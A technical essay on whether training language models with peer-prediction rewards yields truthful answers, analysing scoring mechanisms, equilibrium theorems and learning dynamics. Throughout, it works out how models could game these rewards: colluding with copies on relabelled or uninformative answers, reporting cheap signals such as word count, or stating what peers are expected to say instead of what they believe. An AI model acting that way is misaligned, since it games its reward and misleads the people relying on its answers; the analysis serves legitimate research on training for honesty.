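# Does training language models on peer-prediction rewards make them truthful?

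## Peer-prediction scores and reinforcement learning

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers when no answer key exists. The score is a payment, or in machine learning a reward, that depends only on how one agent's report relates to other agents' reports. Economists and computer scientists designed these scores for people, such as diners reviewing a restaurant or students grading one another's essays. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the idea in 2005. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), their version works only if the designer already knows how the agents' observations correlate, a requirement that later designs relax. Many of these mechanisms are incentive compatible, meaning that truthful reporting is an equilibrium. An agent who expects everyone else to report truthfully cannot expect to gain by reporting anything else.

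Training a language model usually requires someone who can tell good answers from bad ones, and for very hard questions there may be no such person. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore used a peer-prediction score to train a model. They argue from the theory behind the score that models trained on it have an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers. In slides for a talk on this work, Qiu and colleagues say they hope for a harder-to-game alternative to training on human feedback.

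It is unsettled whether training on such a reward leads to honest answers, and there are at least three possible outcomes. The model may learn to report what it believes. It may learn to exploit errors in the score, for example by writing in a style that raises the score regardless of content. Or several models may settle into a collusive policy, in which they give untruthful reports that score well because the reports match one another, whether or not the models agreed to do this.

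### Why agreement alone is a bad reward

The simplest peer-prediction score rewards two agents whenever their answers match. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) points out that this gives anyone who expects to be in the minority an incentive to answer falsely. Suppose that workers inspect photos of machine parts and that a worker sees a fault in one photo out of five. A worker who sees a fault thinks there is a 40 percent chance that her colleague also saw it. She therefore expects to match her colleague 40 percent of the time if she reports the fault and 60 percent of the time if she answers "no fault", so she does better by denying what she saw.

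Rewarding agreement also rewards workers who never look at the photos. If they all label every photo "no fault", they always agree without any effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, observed that with a single task it is difficult to tell this "blind agreement" from the agreement of two careful observers. Their remedy is to use several tasks and subtract workers' agreement across different tasks from their agreement on the same task. Careful observers agree more often about the same photo than about two different photos, while workers who always say "no fault" agree just as often in both cases, so the subtraction removes agreement that has nothing to do with the photo.

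The resulting score is the Correlated Agreement (CA) mechanism. In the two-answer version that Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, analyse, Alice's payment for task $t$ is

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[\hat{x}_t = \hat{y}_t] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{x}_t = \hat{y}_{t-1}]$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is Alice's report on the task, $\hat{y}_t$ is Bob's report on the same task, $\hat{y}_{t-1}$ is Bob's report on the previous task, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two reports match and 0 otherwise. If her colleague is truthful, the worker who saw a fault now expects a score of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for reporting it and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for denying it.

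In a symmetric example, Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, 0 or 1, about each task. Both signals are 1 with probability 0.4, both are 0 with probability 0.4, and each of the two possible mismatches has probability 0.1. If both report truthfully, their reports on the same task agree with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Signals on different tasks are independent and each is 1 half the time, so reports on different tasks agree with probability 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The expected score is the difference between these two probabilities, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

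| Alice's reports | Bob's reports | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across tasks | Expected CA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | truth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| flipped signal | flipped signal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| truth | flipped signal | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| always 1 | truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always 1 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under plain agreement, two agents who always answer 1 would earn 1 each and beat the truthful pair, who earn 0.8. The CA mechanism brings them down to zero. Always giving the same answer is an example of an uninformative policy, meaning one whose reports do not depend on the agent's signal. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, explain why all such policies earn zero. They define a matrix

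$$\Delta_{ij} = \Pr(i, j) - \Pr(i)\,\Pr(j)$$

where $\Pr(i, j)$ is the probability that Alice receives signal $i$ and Bob receives signal $j$ on the same task, and $\Pr(i)$ and $\Pr(j)$ are the probabilities of each signal taken alone. An entry records how much more often the two signals occur together than chance would produce. The expected payment is the sum of $\Delta_{ij}$ times the score for the pair of reports that the agents give after seeing $i$ and $j$. In the example the entries are 0.15 for matching signals and −0.15 for mismatches. Truthful agents collect the two positive entries and avoid the negative ones. An agent who ignores her signal collects positive and negative entries alike, and each row and column of the matrix sums to zero.

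The correction does not distinguish truthful reporting from an equilibrium in which all agents relabel their signals in the same way. Shnayder and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice, because people would have to coordinate on the relabelling and would gain nothing by it. This argument is weaker for copies of one language model, which already share the same tendencies and could relabel in the same way without coordinating.

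Rewarding exact matches can also encourage misreporting when a question has more than two possible answers. On a five-point grading scale, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 should expect her peer to give it a 1 or a 2. Both graders can then gain by reporting 1 for every essay that deserves either grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses to see how often graders' signals are distinct enough to prevent this. They were distinct enough for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. The general CA mechanism therefore rewards every pair of reports whose signals are positively correlated, whether or not the reports match, and its designer has to know or estimate which pairs these are.

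### The log-ratio score

Two language models rarely write the same paragraph, so for free-form answers a designer needs something other than a count of matches. Schoenebeck and Yu, in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023), divide the work among three roles. The target gives an answer, the expert predicts that answer, and the source supplies information that may help the expert. Qiu and colleagues adapt this to language models. They score the source's answer $A_s$ by how much it improves the expert's prediction of the target's answer $A_t$:

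$$\text{score} = \log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{expert}}(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{expert}}(A_t)$$

In practice, the expert is a language model. It reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the current question with the source's answer. The software records the log-probability that the expert assigns to the target's exact answer. It then repeats this without any of the source's answers, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is the score. Qiu and colleagues score whole answers, including the reasoning, which are typically 300 to 1,000 words long. They note that the reasoning dominates the score because it makes up most of the text.

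The idea is that a well-informed source can help the expert foresee even the mistakes of a less informed target, whereas an ignorant source cannot help it foresee the answers of a well-informed one. The average score makes this precise. Suppose that the expert is correct, so that its probabilities equal the true frequencies $P$ of the participants' reports. Averaging over all pairs of answers gives

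$$\sum_{a_s, a_t} P(a_s, a_t) \log \frac{P(a_t \mid a_s)}{P(a_t)} = I(A_s; A_t)$$

which is the definition of mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. In the binary example, a match scores log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 with natural logarithms and a mismatch scores log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. Matches occur 80 percent of the time, so the average is about 0.19. A constant answer leaves a correct expert's prediction unchanged and earns zero. Garbling an answer can never increase its mutual information with another answer, which is the central step in the proof that truth-telling pays best. Relabelling all the answers leaves mutual information as it was, so flipped reports tie with truthful ones here as well.

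A real expert will not be correct. If its forecasts follow some other distribution $Q$, a little algebra shows that the average score becomes

$$I(A_s; A_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[D(P_{t \mid s} \,\|\, Q_{t \mid s})\big] + D(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. The term with the minus sign is the expert's error after it has seen the source's answer, and the last term is its error beforehand. A source can therefore raise its score without conveying anything about the question, simply by correcting the expert's poor expectations of what the target's text looks like. Even a source that produces the same text every time could earn a positive score in this way. Answer length is one feature that might serve. It is an example of a cheap signal, an easily read feature that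 agents share and can report in place of what they believe.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: it assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ given a prompt $x$, and the numbers $\theta$ are its adjustable weights. Policy-gradient methods sample outputs from the policy, score them, and shift the weights so that each sampled output becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. The direction of the shift is, on average,

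$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

Most implementations first subtract a baseline from the reward, so that better-than-average outputs become more likely and worse-than-average outputs less likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant, GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the rewards in a group of four are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the adjusted values are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four answers earn the same reward, the reward doesn't make any of them more or less likely. In the paper's example, an invented fact and an honest "I don't know" both receive −1 for not being correct, so training cannot teach the model to prefer the honest answer.

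Developers usually add a penalty that holds the model near its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training objective becomes the expected value of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

On average the second part equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two policies, hence the name KL penalty. For a fixed reward the best policy has a closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

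$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the binary example with a truthful peer, a truthful answer earns 0.6 more on average than a flipped one. With $\beta = 1$ the optimum multiplies the starting odds of a truthful answer by about 1.8, and with $\beta = 0.1$ by about 400. A strong penalty can thus keep an honest model honest under a poor reward, and it can equally keep a dishonest model from improving much under a good one. Results from a trained model have to be read with this in mind.

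Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, aims at the same objective without a reinforcement-learning loop. It takes pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Solving the closed form above for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary supervised training can minimise:

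$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only $\pi_\theta$ changes during training, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises. To turn peer-prediction scores into such pairs, Qiu and colleagues take the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question.

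Their training is offline, so the answers and their scores stay fixed while the model changes. In online training, such as GRPO, the model keeps producing new answers, and each one is scored. A model trained offline can learn only those tricks that already distinguish high-scoring from low-scoring answers in the fixed set, while one trained online can discover new tricks and repeat them. If its peers are copies that change along with it, the score for a given answer also shifts during training, and matching habits can reinforce one another. The closed form above assumes a fixed reward, so it no longer predicts the result of such training.

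### Truthful reports and accurate reports

A truthful report states the agent's own signal or belief, and it can still be wrong about the world. A puzzle from a talk by Qiu and colleagues illustrates this. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3; how many full turns does it make? The correct answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. A model that works out 3 and reports 3 is truthful, even though its answer is wrong. If it instead reports 4 because it expects its peers to say 4, its answer is correct but its report is untruthful.

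The theorems on peer prediction concern truthfulness, meaning whether agents report what they believe. When all the agents hold the same misconception, truthful reports of it can score very well. The benchmarks in common use mostly measure accuracy, since they compare answers with a key. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests that claim to measure honesty actually measure accuracy too. In the main training result for peer prediction, Qiu and colleagues likewise describe accuracy as recovered truthfulness. They measured it on questions whose answer keys they withheld from training.

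Wei and colleagues come somewhat closer to measuring whether a model abstains instead of guessing. Their truthfulness score, which still requires an answer key, is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it on factual questions with access to retrieved documents. When the reward treated abstentions as errors, the model answered 60.3 percent of questions correctly and 39.5 percent wrongly. When the reward treated abstentions as neutral, the model gave slightly fewer correct answers (56.6 percent) and about half as many wrong ones (19.4 percent).

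MASK tests truthfulness more directly. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a test that first elicits what the model believes, then pressures it to lie and checks whether its statement contradicts that belief. MASK contains more than 1,500 examples, including requests to invent statistics or to continue a draft containing falsehoods. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. An increase in accuracy after training is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model has become more truthful.

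### Computing what pays and learning from samples

Equilibrium theorems describe an agent who knows how signals are distributed, expects the other agents to behave in a certain way, and chooses the report with the highest expected payment. Feng and colleagues object that this assumes fully rational agents and does not explain how independent agents would arrive at the equilibrium. The training update involves no reasoning about the score, but a capable language model might do so while it answers, and Qiu and colleagues claim that honesty is optimal in that case too.

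In the binary example, the direction of training depends on how truthful the model is at the start. Suppose a model reports its signal truthfully with probability $p$, flips it otherwise, and has a copy of itself as its peer. A truthful sample then gets an average reward of $0.3p - 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3(2p - 1)$, and a flipped sample gets the negative of that. At $p = 0.9$ the averages are 0.24 and −0.24, so training favours truth. At $p = 0.2$ they are −0.18 and 0.18, so training favours flipping. If the copy always answers 1, every sample gets zero and the reward favours neither report.

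An agent that best-responds to truthful peers would choose the truthful report even if it had never given one before. In reinforcement learning, the reward makes that report more likely only after the policy has produced it by chance and it has outscored the other samples. The same update reinforces an untruthful answer that happens to score well.

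## Theory: what the equilibrium theorems assume

People expect peer-prediction training to produce honest models because of an equilibrium theorem, which Qiu and colleagues extended from Schoenebeck and Yu's three-agent mechanism to any number of agents. Each participant $i$ has a private answer $A_i^*$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$. The prior $\mathcal{P}$ is the joint probability distribution of these answers. All participants and experts know $\mathcal{P}$, but the software that computes the scores does not need it. Each participant reports either $A_i^*$ or $\sigma(A_i^*)$, where $\sigma$ is a function from answers to answers that might, for example, swap right and wrong answers or replace every answer with the same sentence.

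Participants take turns as source and target, and the source receives the log-ratio score. The expert's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities it gave the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. Under Theorem 1, if all agents share the prior, honest answers and honest forecasts together form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so no agent expects to gain by deviating alone. By the same theorem, no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected reward.

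### How the proof works

The proof starts with the expert, which is rewarded by the logarithmic scoring rule. Under this rule, a forecaster maximises its expected score only by stating the probabilities it believes. In the binary example of the previous section, an expert that has seen the source answer 1 believes that the target will also answer 1 with probability 0.8. If it states 0.8, its expected score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. If it exaggerates to 0.99, its expected score falls to about −0.93, because it loses much more when the target does not answer 1.

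The next step concerns a source who considers lying while everyone else is honest. The expert takes the lie at face value and forecasts the target's answer accordingly. The source's expected loss from lying is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\mathcal{P}(A_t^* \mid A_s^*)}{\mathcal{P}(A_t^* \mid \sigma(A_s^*))}\right] = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid A_s^*)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid \sigma(A_s^*))\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

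The right-hand side is the average KL divergence between the forecast after an honest answer and the forecast after the lie. A KL divergence is never negative, so a source cannot raise her expected score by being the only one to lie. In the binary example, a lone liar's expected score falls from 0.19 to −0.64 if she flips her signal, and to −0.22 if she always answers 1.

It remains to compare honest reporting with other equilibria. With a correct expert, the average score is the mutual information between the two reports, which garbling cannot increase. This rule, the data-processing inequality, applies once to the source and once to the target:

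$$I(A_s^*; A_t^*) \;\ge\; I(\sigma_s(A_s^*); A_t^*) \;\ge\; I(\sigma_s(A_s^*); \sigma_t(A_t^*))$$

The inequality for the target depends on the logarithmic scoring rule. Schoenebeck and Yu show that a source would also report truthfully under any other strictly proper scoring rule, but truth-telling might not earn the highest total payment. They also cite a proof that no mechanism without access to the prior can pay more for truth than for a consistent relabelling, so the tie with the flipped equilibrium is unavoidable.

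The adaptation lost two properties of the original mechanism. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that truth-telling is a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone loses some reward. Their proof assumes that any two different signals of the source lead the expert to different forecasts in at least some circumstances. Theorem 1 has no such assumption, so a participant can give a false answer without losing any reward. Qiu and colleagues' slides also describe a participant who has no incentive to reveal something only she knows, because revealing it does not help the expert to predict anyone. The score therefore fails to reward knowledge that only the best model in a pool has, which is awkward for a method intended for very capable models.

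The other lost property concerns the experts' payments. Theorem 1 states that every agent is paid the most when participants are truthful, but the proof ranks only the participants' payments. Experts earn the most when answers are easy to predict. In the binary example, an expert expects about −1.19 per round if the participants are truthful and 0 if they always answer 1, which is also an equilibrium. Schoenebeck and Yu deal with this by subtracting three times the expert's first log-probability from the source's payment, rather than subtracting it once. The payments in a round then add up to twice the mutual information, which truth-telling maximises. Qiu and colleagues dropped the factor of three to get a more stable evaluation metric, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee about total payments. Without the factor, the payments in a round add up to $2\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s)$,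 which is highest when the target's answer is certain. A single network that played every role and trained on the sum would therefore maximise its reward by always giving the same answer.

### From equilibrium to training

Qiu and colleagues infer from Theorem 1 that training on the scores leads to honesty. This inference is sound in one case, when a single model trains against peers that stay honest and the expert's forecasts are correct. The score is then a fixed reward, and honest reporting maximises it, at least among policies that depend only on the model's personal answer.

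If the peers are copies of the model, every update changes all of them together. An equilibrium is a weaker safeguard here, because it only rules out gains from one agent departing from honest reporting while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave collusion to further research. The payment ranking provides some protection against joint departures. If all the participants change how they turn personal answers into reports, and the expert learns to interpret the new reports, their average score cannot rise above the honest level.

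But other equilibria exist, and a group of models may end up in one even if it gives them a lower reward. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer-prediction methods always have uninformative equilibria. If everyone else ignores their private information when reporting, an agent gains nothing by using its own. Whether a group of models avoids such an equilibrium depends on where training starts and how the models learn, and Theorem 1 does not cover either.

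### Cheap signals

Theorem 1 assumes that a participant knows only her own answer. A language model also receives the question, and it may have learned a lot about how other models tend to answer similar questions. With this extra information, a participant can gain by misreporting even when everyone else is truthful. Suppose her signal is 0, but she can tell from the wording that the question misleads most people and that her peer will answer 1 with probability 0.9. The expert misses the clue and interprets her answer in the usual way. Her expected score is then 0.1 × 0.47 − 0.9 × 0.92 ≈ −0.78 if she reports 0, and 0.9 × 0.47 − 0.1 × 0.92 ≈ 0.33 if she reports 1. A model that solves the circle puzzle correctly but predicts that its peers will answer 3 is in the same position.

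Shared information also lets agents coordinate. Gao and colleagues study students who grade one another's essays. Each student can put in the effort to read an essay carefully and get a high-quality signal, or glance at it and get a low-quality one, such as its length or formatting. In the simplest case, the low-quality signal is unrelated to the essay's merit, but all the students see the same one. Gao and colleagues ask whether a mechanism can make truthful grading Pareto dominant, meaning that it rewards every student at least as much as any other equilibrium does. They consider "universal" mechanisms, which work for any group of three or more agents and require no knowledge of how the signals are distributed.

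For every universal mechanism, there is an environment in which all the agents prefer the equilibrium where they report an easy signal to the one where they report the valuable signal, which requires careful reading. The proof relies on the fact that the mechanism computes payments from reports alone, so it cannot distinguish between two signals with the same pattern of correlation. Suppose the mechanism can elicit signals with either of two patterns, and one pattern pays better. If the easy signal follows the better-paying pattern and the valuable signal follows the other, all the agents earn more by reporting the easy signal. If every pattern pays the same, the agents still prefer to report the easy signal once careful reading takes some effort.

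In the binary example, agents can score much higher by ignoring their signals than by being truthful. Suppose both answer 1 when the question has an even number of words, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. Their answers always match on the same question and match half the time across questions. Their CA score is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for truthful agents, and their log-ratio score can reach log 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.19. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the reports are not functions of the personal answers.

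The log-ratio score is partly protected because the expert also reads the question. If the expert knows the convention and can count the words, it predicts the target's answer before seeing the source's, and the score falls to zero. Schoenebeck and Yu give a similar reason for preferring experts who can examine the item. This protection covers only features the expert can detect, and Qiu and colleagues recommend experts much weaker than the participants. A large model may respond to many features of a question that a small one cannot recognise.

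Agents can also share a bias without conspiring. *Calibrating “Cheap Signals” in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) considers well-meaning reviewers who unconsciously favour papers with long proofs. In one of its illustrations, 80 percent of careful reviewers would accept a paper, but half of the actual reviewers reject it without reading it properly, so only 40 percent accept it. To correct for such biases, the paper has reviewers predict one another's ratings and subtracts the expected rating from the actual one. This works only if the reviewers' predictions take the bias into account. Likewise, the subtraction in the log-ratio score removes a shared habit only if the expert's first forecast already allows for it.

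Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. A student whose report is checked receives a payment based on agreement with the assistant, and everyone else receives a constant amount. Let $c$ be the cost of careful reading and let $y_h$ and $y_l$ be the expected payments for a checked report based on the high-quality and the low-quality signal. Careful, truthful grading is then the best strategy whatever the other students do, provided that the probability of a check is above

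$$p = \frac{c}{y_h - y_l}$$

If $c$ is 0.03, $y_h$ is 0.3 and $y_l$ is 0, ten percent of the reports need checking. Gao and colleagues also consider paying the unchecked students through peer prediction instead of a constant. For the existing universal mechanisms, including the CA mechanism, they prove under mild conditions that this never lowers the number of checks required to make truthful grading Pareto dominant, and may raise it. Peer prediction gives students who coordinate on the low-effort signal a reason to keep doing so, and the checks have to outweigh that reason. For language models, this suggests that a developer who has reliable answers to a random sample of the questions may do better to train on those answers alone. That is of little use when nobody can supply reliable answers, the case Qiu and colleagues have in mind.

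### An expert that does not adapt

The two parts of Theorem 1 make different assumptions about the expert. A participant who lies alone scores lower because the expert still takes her answers at face value. The comparison between equilibria assumes that the expert has learned what everyone's reports now mean, which Qiu and colleagues mention in a note at the end of their proof. The table gives the expected log-ratio score in the binary example for an expert that keeps the forecasts suited to truthful participants and for one that relearns what the reports mean.

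| Source's reports | Target's reports | Fixed expert | Expert that relearns |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | truth | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| flipped signal | truth | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| always 1 | truth | −0.22 | 0 |
| always 1 | always 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| even word count | even word count | 0.47 | 0.69, or 0 if the expert can count the words |

With the fixed expert, a match always earns 0.47 and a mismatch always loses 0.92. This rewards agreement, so two agents who always answer 1 earn more than twice as much as two truthful ones, which is the flaw the CA mechanism was meant to remove. Both agents have to stop answering truthfully for this to happen, so it can't happen when a model trains against honest peers with fixed answers. An expert that relearns removes the reward for constant answers, but it also removes the penalty for a lone source who consistently flips her signal.

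An expert whose weights stay fixed during training lies between these extremes. A good forecaster could notice from the three earlier questions in its prompt that a participant always answers 1. How much a small model learns from three examples is an empirical question. If the targets' answers and the examples are also fixed, the score is a fixed reward model. Training then favours whatever text scores highly, and the proof's guarantee that this text is honest holds only if the expert's forecasts are correct.

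Others who use language models as forecasters state this condition explicitly. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces two peer-prediction mechanisms for written reviews. Its theoretical results depend on what its authors call a "strong" assumption, that the language model's predictions match the true distribution of reviews. Schoenebeck and Yu also discuss replacing the expert with a learning algorithm. They warn that an algorithm that cannot see the items may fail, for instance when two people agree about dramas but always disagree about comedies. They suggest that a variant of their mechanism, which pays the target instead of the source, may be more robust. This variant requires only that the second forecast, which can draw on many agents' answers, be better than the first. The version that Qiu and colleagues adapted requires the algorithm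 to improve its forecast using one source's answer.

Qiu and colleagues argue that their assumptions fit best when the participants are much stronger than the expert, because the theory treats a capability gap as private information that the expert lacks. But even without private information, the expert in Theorem 1 knows the prior and calculates with it perfectly. A small language model lacks the information and also can't correctly forecast a larger model's text, and the theorem accounts only for the missing information.

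### Agents with different priors

Qiu and colleagues regard the shared prior as the biggest obstacle to using the theory in practice, since different models learn from different data. Their Theorem 2 replaces it with a weaker assumption, that the prior of each participant and each expert is an independent draw from one distribution of priors. Two constants limit how extreme these priors can be. $I_0$ is the largest association, on a log scale, that any prior allows between two participants' answers. $L_0$ is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. With $C = I_0 + L_0$, the theorem requires at least the following number of participants, and as many experts:

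$$\frac{16\,C}{\epsilon}\,\log\left(\frac{C}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. With probability $1 - \delta$, honest reporting is then an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ on average by deviating alone. The theorem applies to a slightly different score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, and it does not rank honest reporting against other equilibria.

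If a multiple-choice question has four options, and $C = 5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 800 × log(50 + 80) ≈ 3,900 participants and as many experts. Setting $C$ to 5 is not extreme, since Qiu and colleagues give the example of agents who always assign each option a probability of at least 1 percent, which allows the sum to reach about 9.

Free-form text makes the requirement much larger. Qiu and colleagues mention the set of all text strings shorter than 1,024 characters as a possible $\mathcal{A}$. With 128 different characters, the logarithm of the size of this set is about 4,960, so the bound is about 4 million if the other values stay the same. But the constants would change too. If two models' log-probabilities differ by 0.5 per token (a word or part of a word), they differ by 250 over a 500-token answer, and putting 250 in place of 5 raises the bound to about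 200 million. Accepting an $\epsilon$ of 5 instead of 0.1 brings the bound back to 4 million, but it lets a liar gain up to 5 per answer.

The bound is a sufficient condition, so honest reporting may be an approximate equilibrium in far smaller pools. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for pools below the bound, such as the four participants and one expert in the published training run. The theorem also assumes that participants' priors are drawn independently. Four copies of one model share a single prior, so they count as one draw from the distribution, and models that different companies trained on much the same web text are not fully independent either.

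The proof also suggests that the stated bound is too low. In the theorem, the required number of agents grows roughly in proportion to $1/\epsilon$. The appendix refers to a term in the theorem's condition that does not appear there:

$$\frac{16 L_0}{\epsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{L_0}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

This term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true mean. Halving the error usually takes a sample four times as large, so one would expect a dependence on $1/\epsilon^2$. With $L_0 = 2.5$, half of the total assumed above, the term alone comes to about 22,000 for the multiple-choice question. The proof also moves from an arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities to a geometric average of their priors without explaining why the two should agree. The figures are therefore best read as rough indications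 of scale.

A model can learn to lie even when honesty is a valid $\epsilon$-equilibrium. In the binary example the honest score is 0.19, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is about half of it. Training algorithms have no threshold below which they ignore a gain, unlike people, who economists sometimes assume will not bother to pursue small ones. If an untruthful answer scores 0.05 more than an honest one and the KL penalty is $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of the untruthful answer by $e^{5}$, or about 150. Under GRPO, if two untruthful answers in a group of four each score 0.05 more than the two honest ones, the adjusted rewards are the same as they would be for a gap of 5. DPO uses only the order of the two answers in a pair, so the size of the gap has no effect.

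### Larger pools and trained experts

One of Qiu and colleagues' two main replies to these problems is to reward the expert for accurate predictions, as Theorem 1 already provides. An expert that kept training on this reward would learn to expect constant answers and stop rewarding them. It might also learn some of the signals that are easy to produce, as far as its ability allows. Qiu and colleagues did not use this reward in their experiments because, they argue, weak models already work well as experts and tend not to be deceptive. An honest expert can still be out of date, though. Their slides list training all three roles together as a direction for future work. This would require keeping the expert's reward separate from the participants' or restoring the factor of three, since experts benefit from predictable answers.

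Their other reply is to make the pool large and diverse, and they suggest adding people to it. They hope this will handle disagreement between priors, knowledge that only one participant has, and collusion, and they compare it to the way blockchains tolerate some dishonest members. In the same slides, they describe this remedy for private knowledge and collusion as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". Diversity should help against habits peculiar to one family of models, but it helps less against features that every participant can see, such as answer length. The result of Gao and colleagues also holds for any pool of three or more agents.

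## Theory: when learning agents converge to truthful reports

The equilibrium theorems show that agents who already report truthfully have no reason to stop, but not that agents who learn from rewards would become truthful. That depends on how the agents learn and where they start, and the binary example is simple enough to work out the effect of both.

### Two learners in the binary example

Suppose Alice sometimes reports her signal, sometimes flips it, and sometimes gives an answer unrelated to it. Let $a$ be her probability of telling the truth minus her probability of flipping, and let $b$ be the same difference for Bob. An agent is always truthful at 1 and always flips at −1. At 0, the agent's reports carry no information about the signal.

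Under the CA mechanism, two truthful or two flipped reports score 0.3 on average, a truthful and a flipped report score −0.3, and an unrelated answer scores 0. The expected score is therefore $0.3ab$. For other signal distributions, Feng and colleagues derive a formula with $2[P(1,1)P(0,0) - P(1,0)P(0,1)]$ in place of 0.3.

In gradient ascent, each agent changes its own behaviour in the direction that raises its score and treats the other agent as fixed. If $t$ is the number of updates times the step size, this gives

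$$\frac{da}{dt} = 0.3\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 0.3\,a$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that $a + b$ grows exponentially while $a - b$ shrinks. Both agents therefore become truthful if $a + b$ is positive at the start, and both end up flipping if it is negative. Suppose Alice starts at 0.6 and Bob at −0.4. Alice at first earns more by flipping, because Bob mostly flips. Bob earns more by telling the truth, because Alice mostly does. Bob's value crosses zero while Alice's is still positive, and from then on both values rise to 1.

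When $a$ and $b$ are both zero, neither agent can gain by changing alone. This uninformative equilibrium is unstable, because a small departure by both agents in the same direction keeps growing. The growth is slow at first, so two agents that start at 0.01 need more than six times as much training to become fully truthful as two that start at 0.5.

The agents' learning speeds also matter. If Alice's step size is four times Bob's, her starting value counts half as much as his. If Bob does not learn, only his starting value matters, so a model that trains against fixed honest peers ends up honest whatever its own starting value.

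If both answers come from copies of one model, then $a = b$ and the sign of $a$ alone decides the outcome, since there is no partner with a better starting value to change it. The same model can have different values of $a$ on different kinds of question. Suppose it is mostly truthful, with $a = 0.8$, but usually reports the opposite of what it believes on questions whose answers contradict a popular opinion, where $a = -0.4$. The two signals are equally common, so the expected score on each kind of question depends only on the model's behaviour on that kind. Training makes the model fully truthful on most questions and consistently untruthful on the rest, unless what it learns on one kind carries over to the other.

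A model that never flips can still learn to answer untruthfully if it starts with too low a probability of telling the truth. Suppose it tells the truth with probability $a$ and otherwise answers 1 when the question has an even number of words and 0 when the number is odd. When its peer is a copy, a truthful answer earns $0.3a$ and an answer based on the word count earns $0.5(1 - a)$. These rewards are equal at $a = 0.625$, so training leads to truthful answers if the model starts above that value and to answers based on the word count if it starts below.

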